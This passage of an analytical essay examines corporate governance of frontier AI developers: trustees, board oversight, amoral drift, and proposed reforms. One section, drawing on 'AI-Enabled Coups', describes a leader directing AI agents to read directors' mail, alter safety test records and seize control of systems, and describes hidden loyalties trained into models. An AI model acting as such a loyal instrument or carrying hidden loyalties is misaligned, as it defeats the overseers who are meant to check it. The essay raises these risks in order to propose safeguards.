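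If a leader is reckless and the company is losing value, investors and partners will probably support his removal. They might have done so at OpenAI if the accusations against Altman had included financial misconduct. If a leader is cautious and investors are impatient, the leader will side with the oversight body. But the body has no such allies when a leader is both dangerous and successful, because everyone else with influence benefits from his success. OpenAI's directors were in roughly this position in November 2023. This is also the most likely form of the problem at a frontier developer, since a leader whose company was failing would have much less power to abuse.

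Companies could reduce the conflict by letting one group start a dismissal and another confirm it. For example, Anthropic's trustees could be allowed to ask the Class A shareholders to confirm the dismissal of a chief executive, in a vote that excluded the founders' Class F share and the founders' own stock. Investors could not start such a vote, so they could not use it to punish an executive for being cautious. If they confirmed the dismissal, the founders and employees would find it harder to reverse. The arrangement would still fail against a leader who made investors rich, and trustees who lost a vote would be worse off than if they had never asked for one.

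### Who restrains the guardians

Frazier told Stokel-Walker that selecting five people to oversee decisions of this size is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Fried and Reiter think it is a bad bet for investors and possibly for the mission too. They call it "double trouble" when guardians harm investors and also achieve the opposite of what they intended.

The main example is Ben & Jerry's, a Unilever subsidiary whose independent directors decided in 2021 not to renew the licence of its Israeli licensee. Several American states then sold their Unilever securities, an activist investor intervened, and Unilever's chief executive resigned during the dispute. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. The directors' attempt to let the licence expire led Unilever, in 2022, to give the licensee everything he needed to sell the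 ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories it controls.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI. Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, and safety-minded researchers, among whom they count Sutskever and Murati, later left to start rivals. The departures are less convincing evidence. Murati had fought for Altman's return, and both she and Sutskever had complained about him before the dismissal, so they might have left anyway.

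Two companies are also a small sample, and Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes. The general point is still sound, because a body with the power to stop a company may use it for a bad reason. A safety halt based on a misreading of the evidence might drive away the people who best understood the danger.

Self-appointing members are a weak check on each other. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, draws two conflicting conditions for success from research on companies owned by foundations. Such companies benefit when the foundation's directors keep some distance from managers, and also when the directors feel like "virtual owners" of the business. Anthropic's one-year terms may serve the first condition, because a trustee has little time to grow loyal to managers, but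 such short terms do little to make trustees feel like owners.

A shareholder override is stronger. Fried and Reiter accept that the override Anthropic adopted in 2023 also made its guardians more likely to do too little, and they predicted that any future company with guardians would copy it. If founders and employees now hold this power, as thezvi reads the prospectus, it no longer protects the investors Fried and Reiter had in mind.

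A better rule would remove trustees for misconduct, such as taking bribes, ignoring their duties or refusing to read the evidence, but not for unpopular decisions, such as delaying a profitable model after an honest inquiry. Courts and public officials can apply that distinction, at least roughly, whereas shareholders, founders and colleagues who vote on whether to keep a trustee don't have to give a reason.

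### The theory of amoral drift

In a 2017 paper, the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of listed companies to abandon their social commitments over time. Their explanation starts with ordinary shareholders who have consciences.

An investor might own 1,000 of a careful company's 100 million shares, worth $50 each. A bidder offers $60 a share and plans to recover the difference by cutting safety work. The investor would gain $10,000 by selling, but she would give up $30,000 to prevent the takeover if the decision were hers alone. If there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares decide the outcome, her concern about the takeover counts for about $3 against the $10,000 gain, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds even if most of them dislike it. Directors who foresee this cut the safety work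 themselves to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Many directors also believe that the law obliges them to maximise shareholders' returns, so Hart and Zingales expect this drift even when there is no bidder.

Proposed remedies for shareholder pressure include mission clauses in the charter, shares with unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations, all of which take power from shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted versions of these remedies, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that they guard against the wrong people. According to the paper, the danger to a private AI company comes from "superstakeholders", employees and suppliers with large stakes in its future profits. An ordinary shareholder can only sell their shares, but superstakeholders can cripple the company by leaving, because it can't replace their skills or computing power.

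The theory explains why these people hold equity as well as how they use it. A young company has too little cash to match what scarce engineers could earn elsewhere, and banks hesitate to lend to it, so it pays them with a share of future profits. Employees who live on a salary prefer a stable employer, but equity makes risk more attractive because they gain far more if a gamble succeeds than they lose if it fails, especially if another developer would hire them the next day. In February 2024, OpenAI's staff finally sold shares to Thrive Capital at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Microsoft's power over OpenAI came from supplying its servers, and Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would effectively stop if Microsoft cut it off from them.

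The chapter therefore concludes that both companies will probably drift toward profit, whatever their charters provide. Events since 2025 partly support this conclusion. OpenAI removed its profit caps, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause. Anthropic's trustees were also slow to use their power. Under the chapter's interpretation of the 2024 charter, they would gain the right to elect a majority of the board eight months after the company had raised $6 billion in total. The chapter estimates that the company reached that total no later than the first half of 2024, and so expected the Trust to have control in 2025. The Trust's directors first formed a majority in April 2026. The trustees may have been unable to find good candidates or reluctant to press the company, but from outside the delay looks like drift in either case.

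Fried and Reiter reply that guardians may do too much, a risk the theory hardly considers. Another reply is that employees can also threaten to leave over safety. Anthropic exists because a group of researchers left OpenAI, and a researcher resigned from Google over its Pentagon contract. The theory assumes that money will usually outweigh conviction. On most readings it did at OpenAI in 2023, but the employees there knew almost nothing about the board's reasons, so we don't know what they would have done if the board had given them a safety case.

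The reply that circumstances have changed is stronger. The chapter describes private companies that are short of cash, whereas Anthropic now has large enough reserves to pay new staff largely in money. Its listing also brought in small shareholders like those in Hart and Zingales's original account, but the founders' votes and the Trust's seats prevent a bidder from exploiting them. Drift at Anthropic therefore can't come through a takeover, but it can still come through the other route, the influence of staff and suppliers. The pauses that both companies made in August 2026, while listings were in prospect, show that drift is not constant. But those pauses followed embarrassing breaches, and the theory concerns the years between such events.

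### A leader who needs fewer people

The staff's power to leave has so far been the board's greatest weakness, but it also limits what a chief executive can do. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) examine what happens when that limit disappears. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, some of whom can refuse. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a small group might need almost no one else's cooperation.

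"AI-Enabled Coups" describes three sources of danger. A leader might command AI systems that are loyal only to him, someone might train hidden loyalties into systems that appear to serve everyone, or a small group might have exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. The paper is mostly about the seizure of states, and it counts the leaders of AI projects among those who might attempt it. The same methods, used on a smaller scale, would be enough to overcome a company board's control.

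Today, a chief executive who suspects that his directors are discussing his dismissal would have to ask an engineer to search colleagues' messages or change safety test records, and the engineer might refuse or tell a director. If AI agents did this work, he could instruct them without involving anyone else. He could learn whom the directors had spoken to, move control of important systems to accounts he trusted, and prepare his response before the board met. In 2023 Sutskever concealed his memo from Altman and sent it to the independent directors in a self-deleting email. Such precautions would offer little protection against agents that could read the company's mail.

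The directors would also find out late because they learn about the company from the people who work there. When fewer people take part in an action, fewer can report it, and a committee that meets every month or two may hear only about the result. The committee could not use its veto over releases, because the chief executive would have released nothing.

No such case has come to light, and the scenario depends on assumptions that may fail. AI systems might refuse improper instructions, since their developers already train them to refuse many things. But companies also run versions with weakened refusals, as OpenAI did in the July 2026 test, and a leader with enough authority might be able to use one of those instead. That test also showed that agents can act inside a company for weeks without any sign that its independent directors knew. Because this was an accident and not a leader's plan,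 it is evidence only of how little directors see.

AI labour could also help a board. AI agents leave logs that are more complete than an employee's memory, and a board could read them without relying on staff who fear for their jobs. A board that received those logs directly might know more about the chief executive's conduct than any previous board. And if a company could run for a month without most of its staff, a threat of mass resignation would put less pressure on directors than it did at OpenAI in 2023. But both advantages would go to whoever controlled the systems at the time of the dispute, which could be the chief executive.

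### Better information

Because every body in the table relies on managers for information, improving that information would help most widely, and it would be fairly easy. Anthropic could publish the trust agreement, including the size of the majority needed to override the trustees, and OpenAI could publish its contract with the SSC. Without these documents, outsiders can't tell how strong the safeguards are and so can't object when they weaken. Publication would not make either body more willing to use its powers. It might reveal that a small majority can override Anthropic's trustees, which would embarrass the company but is a reason to publish.

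A right to ask for information helps only people who know what to ask, so both companies should list events that managers must report without a request, such as a model reaching the open internet from a test, a dispute over whether a model has crossed a danger level, or the departure of a head of safety. The list should set a time limit for reporting in hours, because OpenAI's staff dealt with the June alert in one shift.

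The body would need specialists to read the reports. A staff of twenty at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, less than 0.02% of the OpenAI Foundation's stake when it was worth $130 billion. The Foundation could hire them now. Anthropic's trustees have no money of their own, so the company would have to give them a fund that it could not take back. A $500 million fund yielding 4% would pay for the same staff indefinitely, and would have used less than 0.4% of the reserves Anthropic held in June 2026. Specialists employed by the body would not depend on the chief executive for promotion, but their profession is small and they might want to work for him later.

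Outside evaluators who work inside the company can supply facts that neither managers nor the body's own staff would volunteer. Their value depends on who receives their findings and who sets their questions. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to study one week of the July breach, which excluded the earlier warnings. Evaluators would help restrain both executives and commercial pressure if they reported to the SSC or the Trust and were free to pursue any question, but when they report to management, they mainly help managers who already want the facts.

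### Firmer powers

OpenAI could make its committee more secure by reducing the number of people who serve on both boards. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also direct the company. If only four did, the other seven would be a majority that had never approved the company's plans, and the company's directors could no longer replace a cautious committee without votes from some of those seven. The Foundation's directors would know somewhat less about the business, but Kolter and Christiano already make up for that as observers.

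Anthropic needs a rule that a release above some danger level requires a vote of the full board. Without one, managers may never bring the decision to the board, where the Trust's four seats give it power. A second rule should fill vacancies, for example by letting the trustees' nominee serve temporarily after 30 days. The Trust lacked its majority from May to October 2026, and such a rule would have restored it within a month if the trustees had named someone.

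A succession plan addresses the failure of 2023 more directly than any change in voting rights. Boards of ordinary companies routinely plan for the sudden loss of a chief executive, so a yearly plan would arouse no suspicion. It could name an interim leader who has agreed to serve, the people who would tell the staff and the main computing partner, and the lawyers who would test the evidence before a vote. The plan can make sure that employees hear the board's reasons before a rich partner offers them all jobs, though it can't prevent the offer.

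For an AI company, the plan should also cover its AI systems. The company could require two people from different parts of the organization to approve any use of a model with weakened refusals and any change in who may instruct the most capable internal agents. The logs should be stored where the chief executive can't alter them, with a copy for the independent body. When a leader is dismissed, their access rights should pass immediately to the interim leader. These measures would slow some research and give directors sensitive material that they could leak. But they are the only ones here aimed at a leader who acts through AI systems, and most of them also protect against thieves and careless engineers, which gives managers a reason to accept them.

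*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* looks instead at pay. Companies already use performance share units, which deliver more or fewer shares after about three years depending on results, and a developer could tie the number of shares to safety. Whoever measured safety would then control employees' pay, so the chapter suggests an external referee like Anthropic's Trust. It cites research showing that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social goals in their pay packages, which suggests that boards set those goals too low. The chapter also objects that a three-year award can't reflect a danger decades away. That objection is weaker if the danger is close, and Christiano estimates a 15% risk within three years, about the length of one award.

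The same chapter discusses two kinds of debt. Investors would forgive the first if the company met its social goals, and the second would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission. Borrowing this way would let a company pay staff and suppliers in cash and create fewer superstakeholders. However, few lenders accept low returns for a good cause, so such debt could pay for a safety team but not for a data centre. Anthropic, by comparison, has arranged to borrow up to $42 billion from Broadcom at 9%.

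### Committees by promise or by law

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under the voluntary agreement, each company agrees to create four layers of oversight, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Technical controls monitor what models can do and whether they gain unintended access to other systems. An internal team checks that the controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. A committee of independent directors receives reports from both and is responsible for making sure the company fixes the problems they find.

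The reporting line is the most useful part. A committee that hears directly from an outside auditor has a source of facts the chief executive doesn't control, and none of the AI bodies in the table clearly had one. The committee itself adds little at OpenAI and Anthropic, because OpenAI's SSC and the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee could fill the role. It would be new at Google and xAI, which are also signatories.

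But the accord creates no new legal duty, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Business Standard notes that it sets up no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to agree on standards at regular meetings. Responsibility for fixing problems also does not necessarily include the power to halt a release. At SpaceX, Musk would elect the directors who sat on the committee and could replace any who pressed him too hard. The accord therefore mainly addresses directors' lack of information, and only at companies whose leaders want them to be informed.

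Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who studied the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, want corporate law amended to require AI startups to have an AI safety committee on the board. A legal duty is harder to drop than a promise, which matters because xAI abandoned its public benefit status. But each American state makes its own corporate law. A Delaware amendment would bind OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have committees, but not SpaceX, a Texas corporation, and companies could reincorporate in another state to avoid it. Only a federal law would reach them all, and it would still need to specify who chooses the committee's members.

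Investors and founders cannot vote out public officials, which gives those officials an advantage over any committee. Two attorneys general oversee OpenAI. No attorney general has comparable powers over Anthropic, but the company could amend its trust agreement to let a public office or an independent safety institute sue trustees who neglect the mission. As far as the published terms show, only the company and its larger shareholders can do so now. An outside enforcer would also be the best way to restrain the trustees themselves, because it could act on misconduct without having a vote on their decisions.

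Fried and Reiter's last objection to all of these repairs is that they work one company at a time. If a developer with guardians gives up a profitable opportunity for its mission, developers without them will rush to take it, so guardians at one or two companies may do society little good. The objection is strongest for a capability that several developers are about to reach. It is weaker for an accident inside one company, or for an executive who escapes control there, because an effective restraint at that company prevents the harm whatever its rivals do.

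Tallarita concluded in 2023 that good corporate governance can help during a transition, but the government should quickly recognise its inevitable role in AI safety. He compared AI safety to controlling nuclear proliferation, where governments don't rely on the conscience of company directors.
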